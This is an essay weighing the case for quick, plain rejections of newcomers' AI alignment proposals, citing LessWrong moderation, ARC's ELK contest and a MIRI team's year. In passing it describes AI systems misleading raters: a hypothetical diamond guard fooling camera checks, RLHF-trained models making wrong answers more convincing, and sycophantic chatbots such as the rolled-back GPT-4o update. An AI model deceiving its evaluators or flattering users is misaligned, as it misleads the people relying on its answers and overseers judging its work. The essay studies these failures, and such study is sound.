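# Arguments for fast, blunt feedback on early alignment ideas

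## What fast, blunt feedback is and the argument for it

In AI alignment, fast, blunt feedback means telling people quickly and plainly that their idea for making advanced AI safe will not work. Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want, including systems that may come to understand a situation better than the people supervising them. The field attracts many newcomers, who propose ideas without an established research record in alignment. Some experienced researchers think the most useful and kindest reply to a newcomer's proposal is to say immediately what is wrong with it, without softening the criticism.

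An early alignment idea is a proposal for making advanced AI safe that its author has not yet tested, formalised or discussed with specialists. The author often means it to solve the whole problem. Arbital, an explanatory website, lists typical forms in *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, including a simple utility function (a formula that scores how good each outcome is), one guideline for everyone to follow, and a large diagram of boxes joined by lines. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) adds training one AI to help align another, and thinks most newcomers start from the same short list.

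Many of these ideas first appear on LessWrong, a forum where both alignment researchers and amateurs write. Its moderators read every new user's first submission before it goes live. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they sometimes reject it, usually with a reason. One standard reason is that the post does not address earlier discussion of its topic. Other ideas reach a reviewer as a draft or come up in conversation. Nicholas Kross, commenting under johnswentworth's post, recalls that talking with someone at a conference helped end some bad ideas. Ideas have also been submitted to contests, such as one that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, ran on a single open problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the problem for a general audience.

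The reviewer usually has only the text to judge. The newcomer has run no experiment, and for many proposals no experiment on present systems would be conclusive, because the proposal has to work for AI that can outwit its supervisors. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC's report on the contest problem, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry that a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to devise another, so they look for failures on paper first. johnswentworth argues against waiting for experiments for a different reason. People often already have plenty of evidence about close analogues of a proposal, and that evidence counts even if it didn't come from a formal experiment.

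The usual argument against a proposal is a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training an AI, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might go wrong. The builder then says how the AI should behave in that situation, and the breaker describes some bad behaviour that the same training could produce instead. The builder may object that this story is implausible and ask for details to try to expose a contradiction. If there is one, the breaker needs a new story. The builder must replace the proposal if even one story is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely it is. Neither side has to be fully precise as long as they could be if pressed, so a breaker can sometimes refute a proposal in one sentence.

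Fast, blunt feedback requires a proposal specific enough to be proven wrong. Arbital's page advises newcomers to aim for a contribution stated so crisply that, if it is wrong, somebody else could "shoot it down today".

### A proposal and its flaw

One idea newcomers bring is to reward the AI whenever people rate its answers highly. They reason that people know a good answer when they see one, so an AI that gets high ratings will give good answers.

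Raters can reward only what looks good to them, so they rate a wrong answer that looks right as highly as the truth, and sometimes higher. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how far this could go with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. People rate its plans by watching a prediction of what the security camera will show. One plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, and it gets full marks because the predicted footage looks perfect. The failure is clear-cut, since the diamond is gone and the AI must have somehow represented the swap to predict the footage correctly. A builder might propose more cameras or more attentive raters, but Christiano and colleagues argue that such precautions may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough.

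The proposal closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used technique. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model to score well with the second. Researchers have therefore been able to look for the flaw in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the output, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After the training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely rose. Wrong answers had become more convincing. In one of the question-answering set-ups, evaluators accepted 41.0% of them before training and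 65.1% after. The sizes of the effects may not carry over to current systems, because the models were small and the evaluators hurried, but their direction is the one the counterexample predicts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for one kind of wrong answer, the kind that agrees with a user's mistake. Suppose that before training a model agrees with the mistake with probability *p* and corrects it otherwise. In their idealised account of training, a small amount of optimisation, of strength *β*, changes the probability of agreeing by roughly

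*β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

Agreement therefore grows when the learned reward favours it on average, as expected if raters prefer answers that side with the user. If the model already corrects the mistake nearly every time, *p* is close to zero and almost nothing changes.

OpenAI ran into a version of the problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, made it "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to roll back the update three days later. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

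### Four replies to the same idea

Suppose someone writes the ratings proposal without having heard any of this and sends it to a specialist. The reply may be fast, terse, blunt or harsh, and these are separate properties.

Feedback is fast if it arrives before the author has done much more work on the idea. It is terse if it uses few words, whatever the tone. It is blunt if it states a negative judgement plainly, without adding praise, hedges or reassurance to soften it. It is harsh if it judges the idea and also expresses contempt, anger or a low opinion of the author.

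Speed and bluntness are separate from terseness and harshness. A reviewer who writes four pages the same evening on exactly why a scheme fails is being fast and blunt, but not terse. A two-line rejection that arrives after nine months is terse and blunt, but slow. "Nice start, keep going!" is terse without being blunt. Harsh feedback can also lack bluntness: "I'm sure nobody in the field ever thought of asking people" sneers at the author without plainly stating that the idea fails.

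Replies also differ in whether they give a reason. A bare verdict is a negative judgement without one, while a reasoned verdict names the flaw, even if only in a single sentence. Here are four things the specialist might write back:

- Bare verdict: "This does not solve alignment."
- Terse reasoned verdict: "This does not solve alignment. Raters reward what looks good to them, so a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a right one."
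- Softened reply: "Thank you for sharing this! You've clearly thought hard about it, and human judgement surely has a part to play. I did wonder whether raters might occasionally be taken in by an answer, though you may well have a way round that."
- Harsh reply: "Another one who hasn't read anything. Ask people whether they like it, brilliant. Stop wasting our time."

The author learns from the bare verdict that one specialist thinks the idea fails, but not whether the problem is in a detail or at the core, and has nothing to look up or dispute. The terse reasoned verdict is just as blunt and nineteen words longer, and it gives the author a specific claim. The author can search for that claim, test it, or try to repair the proposal, perhaps by giving raters more time, and then check whether they could still accept a convincing wrong answer.

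The softened reply mentions the same flaw, but as a passing doubt among compliments, so an author could finish reading without realising that the specialist has rejected the idea. Lighter softening, such as adding "Thanks for writing this up" before the terse reasoned verdict and repeating the verdict word for word, keeps the rejection plain.

The harsh reply shows the author what the specialist thinks of newcomers and that the specialist dislikes the idea, but not why. With the sentence about raters added, the reply would still have been insulting, but the author would also have learned what was wrong with the idea.

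The bare verdict and the terse reasoned verdict both mean that the proposal does not solve alignment because it leaves some dangerous case uncovered. Calling the proposal useless would mean that nobody should spend more time on it, which would be false in this case, since Wen and colleagues describe RLHF as the most popular way of training a language model further after its initial training. In a comment under johnswentworth's post, the researcher evhub makes this distinction about proposals to train an AI to help align AI. He thinks these are reasonable directions, but says the problem is that they are "entire research topics unto themselves" and not yet solutions. A reviewer who writes only "this won't work" leaves the author to guess whether the idea is incomplete or useless.

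### The argument for answering fast and bluntly

The case for the practice has four premises.

1. Experienced reviewers have so little time that a reply must be cheap to write, or they will not write it.
2. Most early ideas fail for reasons that specialists already know, and an author who learns this early saves months of work.
3. Softening costs the reviewer time and blurs the message.
4. Recipients can consent to do without softening.

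The conclusion is that reviewers should answer early alignment ideas quickly and without softening, at least where the recipient consents.

The claim about reviewers' time starts from a complaint on Arbital's page that everyone in the field has already heard a dozen terrible proposals for solving the whole alignment problem and probably got little joy from discussing them. This has left "some amount of attentional fatigue". A specialist this tired may have the energy to write a stranger two sentences, but not a page of careful encouragement.

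Premise 2 is about the author's time. In the ratings example, the author might spend half a year building software to collect ratings before anyone mentions the convincing wrong answer. A specialist could have written the same comment in the first week with no more effort, and the author would have had that half-year for something else.

*I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules* objects to softening feedback with a long courteous opening because it makes the recipient "wade through noise to get to signal". Recipients usually consent to blunt feedback by invoking Crocker's rules, which bogus's *Crocker's Rules* defines as authorising others to optimise their messages for information, even at the expense of the recipient's feelings.

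Scarce reviewer time and the months at stake for the author are reasons to answer quickly. The case against softening is based on the burden it puts on the reviewer and its effect on the message. Consent addresses the worry that a plain rejection hurts, since people who prefer cushioning need not waive it. A reviewer who wants to be blunt with everyone, including people who haven't waived cushioning, can rely only on the other three premises.

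The conclusion is also narrower than critics sometimes think. It supports blunt feedback but not harsh feedback. It also doesn't require the feedback to include a reason, so "This does not solve alignment" would satisfy it as well as the version that names the flaw.

The convenience objection is that reviewers defend bluntness as a benefit to learners when it mainly saves the reviewers time and effort. On this view, the newcomer is left with a rejection that may be discouraging, unexplained or both.

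## How scarce reviewers' time is, and what it justifies

The first premise, that reviewers have little time, is right: LessWrong's moderators receive far more submissions than they could answer carefully. This is a strong reason to keep replies short, but a weaker reason to leave out courtesy, which accounts for little of the time a reply takes.

### The queue at LessWrong

In July 2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they thought they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. Most of the posts read as if a language model had written them. A colleague's table put the average nearer 8 a day for the previous month, up from less than one a day earlier. This puzzled Raemon, because the moderators usually had about 30 new users to check each morning, and quite often 60, and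 seemed to reject more than three quarters of them for model-written text. Raemon guessed that the larger figures included other kinds of user, and that users piled up whenever the moderators put off an annoying job.

These are counts of new users, not of alignment proposals, but the two overlap. The LessWrong team commissioned an essay for people in this position, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), which gives a new framework for AI alignment as a typical example of what users believe they have discovered with a chatbot. Chatbots also direct people to the site. A commenter on Raemon's post spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to publish such material, and all of them suggested LessWrong. In September 2025, eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* addressed the wider group of people who believed they had made a scientific discovery with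 the help of a large language model (LLM). Because many more of them were mistaken than right, eggsyntax urged them to check their results even if they felt sure.

The drafts have since become harder to judge. About eight months after the first post, Raemon reported fewer stories about awakened chatbots and more submissions that looked like machine-learning research. In a typical one, the author and ChatGPT have spent months removing parts of a network to see how its behaviour changes. The author often admits having no expertise but describes a good-faith effort to check the work. These drafts sound plausible at a glance but rarely explain why the experiment is interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate work.

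One LessWrong moderator estimated that skimming and rejecting about a dozen obviously model-written posts takes 5 to 15 minutes a day, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds each. That is too little time to find the flaw in an unfamiliar technical argument, so these rejections rest on how the text reads. Software now makes many of them. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* describes a system that scores posts for model-written text and automatically rejects those above a threshold. The moderators planned to lower the threshold and to apply it to established users as well. Established users may include model-written text in labelled blocks, but first-time users may include almost none.

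An earlier rule tried to move some of the effort back to authors. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* told anyone using AI to help with their writing to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. A long, fluent post used to show that somebody had worked on it. A model can now produce one in seconds, and *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* points out that it reads the same whether the idea behind it is valuable or worthless. Experienced readers therefore stop when they recognise the style, and they will occasionally miss something good. A commenter in *Perhaps this is elitist or counter-productive to say but…* agrees that the typical claimed breakthrough isn't real, but argues that nobody can rule out real ones in advance.

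Other sites have the same problem. Cohen (2026), announcing an AI policy for SocArXiv, a server where social scientists post papers before publication, wanted to keep out low-quality work "without spending too much time on each paper". Cohen also wanted to be fair to the many independent researchers who hope to meet scholarly standards but need guidance. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* is by a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, who wants to read and encourage new users. But most of the long, complicated posts from new accounts turn out to be AI-generated, and scanning the day's 15 to 20 titles is enough to make this user want to leave, so newcomers who write without AI lose a reader too.

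So reviewers' time is even scarcer than the argument for blunt feedback requires. For many newcomers, the likely alternative to a blunt reply is a stock rejection or silence, and defenders can fairly say that two plain sentences from a specialist are better than either. This supports giving short replies, but it doesn't show that they have to be blunt.

### What a reply costs

To answer an idea, a reviewer has to read it, find the flaw and write a reply. Softening the reply takes some extra time, as does dealing with the author's response. Reading the idea and finding the flaw take the same time whatever the tone.

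Suppose a specialist sets aside 60 minutes a week for strangers' ideas and needs 10 minutes to read each one and find its flaw. Writing a terse verdict with reasons takes 2 minutes, and softening it takes 3 more. Writing a full explanation instead takes 30 minutes.

| Reply | Minutes per idea | Ideas answered per week |
|---|---|---|
| Terse reasoned verdict | 10 + 2 = 12 | 5 |
| The same, softened | 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 | 4 |
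| Full explanation | 10 + 30 = 40 | 1.5 |

If a reviewer writes full explanations instead of terse verdicts, three or four authors a week get no feedback, compared with one if the reviewer only softens the verdicts. That one author matters, but the table supports terseness far more than it supports leaving out courtesy.

Three minutes is also a generous allowance. The lightest softening, a "Thanks for writing this up" before an unchanged verdict, takes a few seconds. At five seconds per idea, the specialist would still answer 4.97 ideas a week.

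Limited time doesn't justify sending a verdict without a reason either. Once the specialist has found the flaw, leaving it out of the reply saves at most the 2 minutes it takes to write down, which is enough to answer 6 ideas a week instead of 5. Skipping the diagnosis saves much more time, but then the specialist has only an impression to send.

The case for bluntness is stronger if the reviewer recognises the flaw immediately. Suppose reading and diagnosis take 1 minute instead of 10. The specialist could then send 20 terse replies a week but only 10 softened ones, so softening the replies would halve the number of people who get an answer. This may often be true of early ideas, if most of them fail for familiar reasons.

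But a reviewer who keeps seeing the same flaw can write one polite reply and reuse it. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, the administrator of another site describes an automated system that checks new members' topics for signs of AI writing, flags the suspicious ones, and sends a polite explanation with advice and references to the guidelines. LessWrong's commissioned essay does a similar job at greater length. It took hours to write, but a moderator can now link to it in seconds. It promises early on not to be cynical or demeaning, explains why chatbots claim to have woken up, and ends by inviting rejected authors to stay and try again.

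Courtesy can take emotional effort as well as time. *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* collects comments about working with Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation. A former contractor there recalls trying to raise a problem with a bicycle pump, and Soares snapping "Learn!" and leaving the room. The contractor thought a civil refusal would have taken another 30 seconds. Soares agreed that it would have been better to say gently, "Sorry, I don't have capacity for this conversation". He added that such gentle replies did not always feel emotionally realistic for someone of his temperament, though he aimed for them and sometimes managed them.

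The polite refusal would have taken him seconds, and the hard part was staying calm. A specialist reading the thirteenth hopeless proposal may also struggle to stay calm, and the weariness that Arbital's page describes is probably more this kind of strain than a lack of time. But this does little to support blunt feedback, because a reviewer needs the same self-control to be blunt without being harsh.

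### When the author writes back

Defenders of bluntness can answer that the first reply takes less of the reviewer's time than the exchange that follows. The author returns with a repaired proposal, the reviewer has to read that too, and this may go on for weeks.

Another commenter in the MIRI discussion illustrates this with an invented conversation. Tam describes an idea about alignment. Newt names a particular flaw and adds, without much detail, that it is an instance of a general problem. Tam changes the proposal to avoid that flaw, but Newt says this still doesn't address the problem. Tam replies that the change seems to solve the problem as Newt stated it, and that solving such cases one at a time would be real progress. Newt answers that they could continue for several more rounds, with Tam adding parts that only make the unsolved problem harder to see. Newt asks Tam to skip ahead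 and think about the whole class of problem, and Tam feels dismissed.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that each further exchange takes the specialist 8 minutes and that an average author comes back twice. An author who gets a terse first reply then takes up 28 minutes instead of 12, and the specialist can deal with just over two authors a week. Softening the first reply raises the total to 31 minutes, which leaves time for just under two authors. Softening therefore makes up a smaller share of the total than it did without follow-up.

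The defenders' answer therefore works only if softening causes extra follow-up. If a softened reply led to an 8-minute exchange that a plain reply would have prevented, it would take 23 minutes in total instead of 12, and the specialist would answer 2.6 ideas a week instead of 5. This could happen if authors took the compliments as encouragement to continue, which depends on whether softening hides the verdict.

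The dialogue doesn't show this happening, since Newt never softens anything. Tam hears a plain negative judgement twice and keeps arguing because the objection looks answered to Tam. The conversation drags on because Newt describes the particular flaw clearly and the general one vaguely. johnswentworth describes the same misunderstanding in a comment under his own post. He says newcomers often object that a given failure isn't very likely, when they should ask how widely it generalises and what other weaknesses it reveals.

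Concern for the reviewer's time can favour a slightly longer first reply. In the ratings proposal, a reviewer who writes only that someone could fake the camera footage will probably get a reply suggesting a second camera. It would take a little longer to write that a plan can score well by looking good to whoever checks it, however they check it, and a second camera doesn't answer that objection. If the more general sentence takes an extra minute and an exchange takes eight, the reviewer loses no time overall as long as the sentence prevents one exchange in every eight.

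The commenter who invented Tam and Newt thinks Newt could have been more graceful and more helpful, for instance by mentioning past conversations like this one and setting limits. A reviewer can write "I can't discuss revisions, but I hope this is useful" in seconds, and it limits follow-up more directly than bluntness does. Some authors will write back anyway, but the reviewer can leave those messages unanswered, having already said that they can't discuss revisions.

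### Whether the critic has to be senior

The argument's first two premises are in tension if the scarce reviewers are experienced specialists, as assumed so far. If most early ideas fail for reasons that specialists already know, then anyone who has learned those reasons can point them out, and an author needs a senior researcher less when the flaw is more standard.

Some of the standard flaws are already written down. *Alignment Game Tree*, a shared document, lists proposals with objections beneath them. One proposal is to have a model learn human values from the world as it is, then train a second model to pursue them. One objection is that it is unclear how anyone would know the training had worked, or whether the second, more dangerous model would still behave correctly once it was more capable than people. Another is that the proposal "does not solve inner alignment by itself", where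 inner alignment means getting a trained system to actually pursue the goal that its training rewarded. johnswentworth also recommends *List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's catalogue of reasons why advanced AI could be fatal, and has written a series on several common proposals. Raemon, commenting under johnswentworth's post, calls that series somewhat rough and not very comprehensive.

Each additional reader of a list takes none of the reviewer's time, and a list may be easier to argue with. Radford Neal, another commenter there, thinks a newcomer will more readily question the dismissal of an idea when it appears in a paper than when it comes from a mentor in person. But authors can't learn from a list whether an objection applies to their version, or whether their repair works. A beginner who doesn't know what inner alignment is may not recognise the relevant entry.

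Newcomers can also look for flaws in each other's ideas. johnswentworth says he gives the people he mentors "pretty minimal object-level feedback" (feedback on the content of their ideas). His main reason is to keep them from getting used to deferring to his judgement, not to save time. He thinks it is generally best to look for flaws with a group of peers, supplemented by reading and occasional comments from more experienced people. He hopes the people he mentors will learn to find the holes in their own plans and revise them without him. He believes that most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas, but he does not conclude that senior people should spend their time judging those ideas.

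He once gave mentees intensive feedback for a few days so that they could learn to predict what he would say. He called this the "shoulder John" exercise, after the imagined adviser who would raise his objections when he wasn't there. He found it relatively demanding and doesn't think most groups should copy it. But the skill can be passed on. A conference conversation helped end some of Nicholas Kross's bad ideas, and Kross says the other person was playing "shoulder John" at the time. Kross realized that the ideas were really research topics and went on to study the main problems in more depth. Kross also credits a chance meeting with Yudkowsky, so the peer didn't entirely replace a senior critic.

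Borrowed objections also carry a risk. The researcher Jan Kulveit suspects that alignment research has suffered on average from too many people having a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushes them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. johnswentworth replies that he presented the exercise as building a model of him in order to keep it separate from people's own views. He recalls conversations in which he disagreed with a participant, who answered that the imagined John had already said so. The participant had evidently predicted the objection without accepting it. This is encouraging, but it is the mentor's own recollection of one programme, and nobody compared these mentees with a group that got quick verdicts from him instead.

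Peer groups need somewhere to work, and the large number of model-written drafts has made open forums less suitable. A commenter on Raemon's 2026 post suggests that LessWrong raise its general standard and open a separate channel, with a lower standard, for student contributions. The commenter argues that feedback motivates students and improves their work, whereas commenting on mass-produced drafts doesn't improve them and takes attention away from people who would benefit.

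### Language models as first critics

Many newcomers already get their first feedback from a chatbot, which is free and will discuss their idea for as long as they like, but it may simply agree with them. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* claims that a model will call almost any idea good if its coherence is above three out of ten. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update that showed an extreme form of the same tendency.

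*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* argues that asking a model for blunt feedback doesn't work. A model told to be "brutally honest" criticizes everything harshly. Suppose it rejects 95 of every 100 hopeless ideas and also 95 of every 100 promising ones. An author then couldn't tell from a rejection which kind of idea they had. Feedback from a model or a human reviewer is informative only to the extent that the verdicts differ between good ideas and bad ones, and a change of tone doesn't alter that.

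The essay bases its claims on experience with mid-2025 models rather than on measurements, and newer models may discriminate better. An incident from 2026 suggests that authors will still struggle to tell whether they do. In the discussion under Raemon's post about the harder drafts, a commenter argued that LessWrong should judge posts by quality, regardless of who wrote them, and included a condensed version of the argument written by Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model. Raemon found it "kinda contentless" beside the commenter's own paragraphs. After rereading it carefully, the commenter agreed, withdrew much of the original position, and said that a model's text is good enough at first glance to make people forget to criticise it. This was only one exchange, and it was about prose, but an author reading a fluent assessment of their own alignment idea is in much the same position and has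 more reason to want the assessment to be right.

Models are more promising for looking up known objections. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* grants that they are good at the basics of almost every field but become unreliable near the frontier of knowledge. If early alignment ideas mostly fail for well-known reasons, those reasons are part of the basics. Another commenter on Raemon's 2025 post similarly noticed that models in new chats argued against beliefs on what seemed to be a memorised list of bad ones and went along with the rest.

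An author who asks a model "Is my idea good?" therefore invites flattery. It is safer to ask what objections specialists have raised to proposals that reward an AI for high human ratings, and then look up those objections in something a person wrote. The author can also test the model first, by describing a proposal with a known fatal flaw as enthusiastically as their own and seeing whether the model finds the flaw.

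Authors who skip these checks leave the work to reviewers. A model that praises a broken proposal and then recommends posting it on LessWrong adds another draft to the moderators' queue.

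## How early refutation saves months of work

A quick verdict is a good use of a reviewer's limited time if it saves the author much more time than it takes. The second premise is that it does, because most early alignment ideas fail for reasons specialists already know.

The case for early refutation is strongest where nothing else would stop the author. A programmer often discovers a serious mistake when the program crashes, but someone with a flawed scheme for controlling AI that nobody has built yet can keep refining it indefinitely, because no test ever fails. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay encouraging people to enter ARC's contest, warns that it is easy to spend years in alignment theory making "fake progress", writing down insights that only seem important. The essay praises ARC's search for counterexamples because it lets researchers reject many ideas quickly and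 expect some progress every day. An author working alone has no colleagues to look for counterexamples and may have to rely on a stranger's reply.

### The same few ideas

johnswentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". The helper might interpret another AI's internals, point out problems in its plans, or assist with designing an aligned system. Newcomers who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they come up until none are left. Those with a more theoretical background often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI works out what people want from how they behave, or a cooperative version of it. johnswentworth's own first bad idea was a cooperative version, in notes from about 2016 and 2017.

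He also thinks authors take a long time to get past these ideas without help. His impression is that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He expects people to move faster if they actively look for problems with their own plans, and more slowly if they work on the technical details of one approach without asking whether it is the right one.

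In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people through MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers. He estimates that the training saved the median participant about three years, because their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

johnswentworth labels all of this "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions" and says the five-year figure rests on very limited data. The three-year figure has no comparison group, so nobody knows how much similar people would have improved elsewhere over the same summer. He also both taught the participants and judged their ideas. If they mainly learned what sort of project he likes, their ideas would have looked better to him even if they were no better.

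Participants in the programme got little direct feedback from him on their ideas. They spent two days learning to predict his objections and a third learning to predict Yudkowsky's, worked through lists of proposals and objections, and argued in teams. Most changed problem or strategy several times. His estimate is therefore better evidence for meeting objections early, from any source, than for getting a specialist's verdict. He adds that people find it easier to give up a plan if they have a second or third one to move on to. A refutation may save little time for an author who is attached to their only idea.

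### A year at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives a more detailed account of months lost. In it, several members of a MIRI team discuss the year from September 2022 to September 2023, when Nate Soares loosely mentored them. Thomas Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started the project. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience.

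Kwa's team began with the "sharp left turn", the worry that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not. They first asked how it would break existing alignment proposals and how to get round the failures. Later they tried to understand, in an idealised form, how any system reasons about achieving its goals. Kwa recalls that most of the time they would examine a problem, realise it was intractable or not what they really wanted, and abandon it after a few days to months.

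Soares, the team's mentor, talked to them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa thinks a short weekly meeting would have given them much better feedback, but Soares had said that would be more taxing for him. Soares explains that he was happy to fund the team but reluctant to give it much attention, and that he and Hebbar settled on occasional attention as a compromise. The team could therefore follow a mistaken direction for five weeks before Soares could object.

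Near the end, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, who pointed out problems with its research and with its account of how the research would help. Kwa says he would have left the project earlier if he had heard these objections earlier. The main objection was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to leave many easy discoveries. Barnett thinks the team often lost multiple months on work that Soares did not see as promising, and that this should have been avoidable. Some of that time went to two projects for which Soares had given Kwa lukewarm approval.

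Gillen's experience was strongly positive. In September 2023, he wrote that he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He found Soares's advice in the last few months incredibly valuable, and says Soares looked at the team's research and pointed out when it was going wrong. He also estimates that communication problems with Soares made the project take about twice as long. He and Kwa disagree about how good the year was, but both valued being told that they were going wrong.

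They disagree more about what the failed work taught them. Gillen describes trying to design a simple agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. After Gillen fixed that, the agent had to predict its own future planning, which was a new problem, and further repairs exposed more flaws. Gillen discovered nothing new to other researchers, but he came to understand why earlier ones had worked on these problems. Flaws had usually felt small and easy to patch until he built a tiny, concrete version and tried to patch it. Kwa feels that the team learned very little from the directions it abandoned. But in a comment under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he says that many members felt they had learned a lot over the year, and that his own ideas were much better than before.

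These are recollections of one project, and Kwa knew how it had turned out when he said he would have left. He might have been less persuaded in the first month. Shlegeris was also criticising a whole research direction, which is harder to refute in a sentence than a proposal with a known flaw. Still, the team lost months even though it included people who had trained in alignment and met a senior researcher regularly, and a newcomer with no mentor could easily lose as many.

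### Formative and summative evaluation

People who evaluate school courses and software have long distinguished formative from summative evaluation. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) traces the terms to a 1960s debate between Michael Scriven, a founder of evaluation as a discipline, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Formative evaluation takes place while people are still developing something, so that they can improve it. Summative evaluation takes place at or near the end, for someone who needs to know how good it is. A cook who tastes the soup is doing formative evaluation, and the guests who taste it are doing summative evaluation.

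The main reason to evaluate early is that changes are easier to make. Ithaca College's *Formative evaluation* describes how designers of teaching materials try them on individual learners, then on a small group, and finally in conditions close to real use, which lets them correct the larger errors before spending more money. *Formative vs. summative evaluations*, a post on LessWrong, adds that people are reluctant to scrap work they have invested heavily in. It applies the same argument to ideas, recommending that readers challenge an idea's basic assumptions immediately, before anyone builds a dozen further posts on it, while the author can still easily say "oops".

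In the ratings example, an author whose idea is refuted in the first week has only a page of notes to abandon. After six months, the author would have to abandon working software and may prefer to add another feature instead.

"This does not solve alignment" sounds more like a final verdict than a check made during development, and delivering it early doesn't make it useful for improving the idea. *That's Not Good Science!* (2024), a paper on research in interaction design, criticises the pressure to publish for pushing researchers to test prototypes as finished designs before they are ready. Another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that even a good new idea usually starts with a poor explanation, because its author is still working out where it applies. A useful early critic therefore has to separate problems that the author can fix from those at the core of the idea.

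Clinton and Hattie report that Scriven wanted formative evaluation to include an "early-warning summative", so that people would find out during development if the whole project was in trouble. He considered it a dangerous mistake for an evaluator to only list things that needed improvement. This supports telling an author plainly that a proposal fails. However, Scriven also insisted that early evaluation should be as rigorous as final evaluation, because a wrong correction sends the project in the wrong direction. A reviewer can meet that standard in two minutes if the flaw is familiar and clearly applies, but probably not if the idea is new to them.

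### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC answered many ideas this way in early 2022. Its contest asked for ways to make an AI honestly report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. ARC called this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, and illustrated it with the guarded diamond. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a proposal that could handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if a new one would defeat it.

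The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. In an early round, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000.

Some submissions contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and their quality surprised the team. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they overlapped more than it had expected. ARC could sort about 90% of the submissions into a few families and answer each family with one or more counterexamples.

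One family of proposals started from two situations with identical camera footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. ARC wanted to train a "reporter", a model that answers questions about what really happened. The danger was that the reporter would instead give the answers a person would give after watching the footage. Such a reporter would describe both situations identically, while an honest one would distinguish them. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied more.

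ARC's counterexample was a reporter that varies its answers at random, using the AI's internal state to choose among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would differ between the two situations without depending on whether the diamond was still there. An entrant could have spent months devising better measures of variation without noticing this problem, which ARC explains in a couple of sentences.

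The contest is good evidence that many people independently propose ideas with the same flaws. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because experienced people entered too, including ARC board member Holden Karnofsky. ARC had also chosen a narrow problem that its researchers had already studied closely, so they recognised flaws that another specialist might have missed. Nobody measured how long the entrants would have kept working on their ideas without ARC's response, so the contest doesn't show how many months the counterexamples saved.

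### How many months a verdict saves

A simple formula shows what the saving depends on:

expected saving = (1 − *p*) × *s* × (*T* − *L*)

Here *p* is the chance that the idea is good, and *s* is the chance that the reviewer rejects it if it is bad. *T* is the number of months the author would have worked before finding the flaw alone. *L* is the part of that time that would still have been worthwhile for what the author learned, such as a new skill or a better understanding of the problem.

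As an invented example, suppose that 2% of ideas are good and reviewers correctly reject 80% of the bad ones. Suppose also that an author would otherwise take six months to find the flaw in a bad idea, but that the work would teach them something worth two months. Early refutation would then save an average of 0.98 × 0.8 × (6 − 2), or about 3.1 months per idea.

In the earlier example, the specialist spent 12 minutes on a short verdict with reasons. Even if the estimate of 3.1 months is a hundred times too high, those 12 minutes still save the author about a day. This is the strongest form of the premise because it holds even if the estimates are very wrong.

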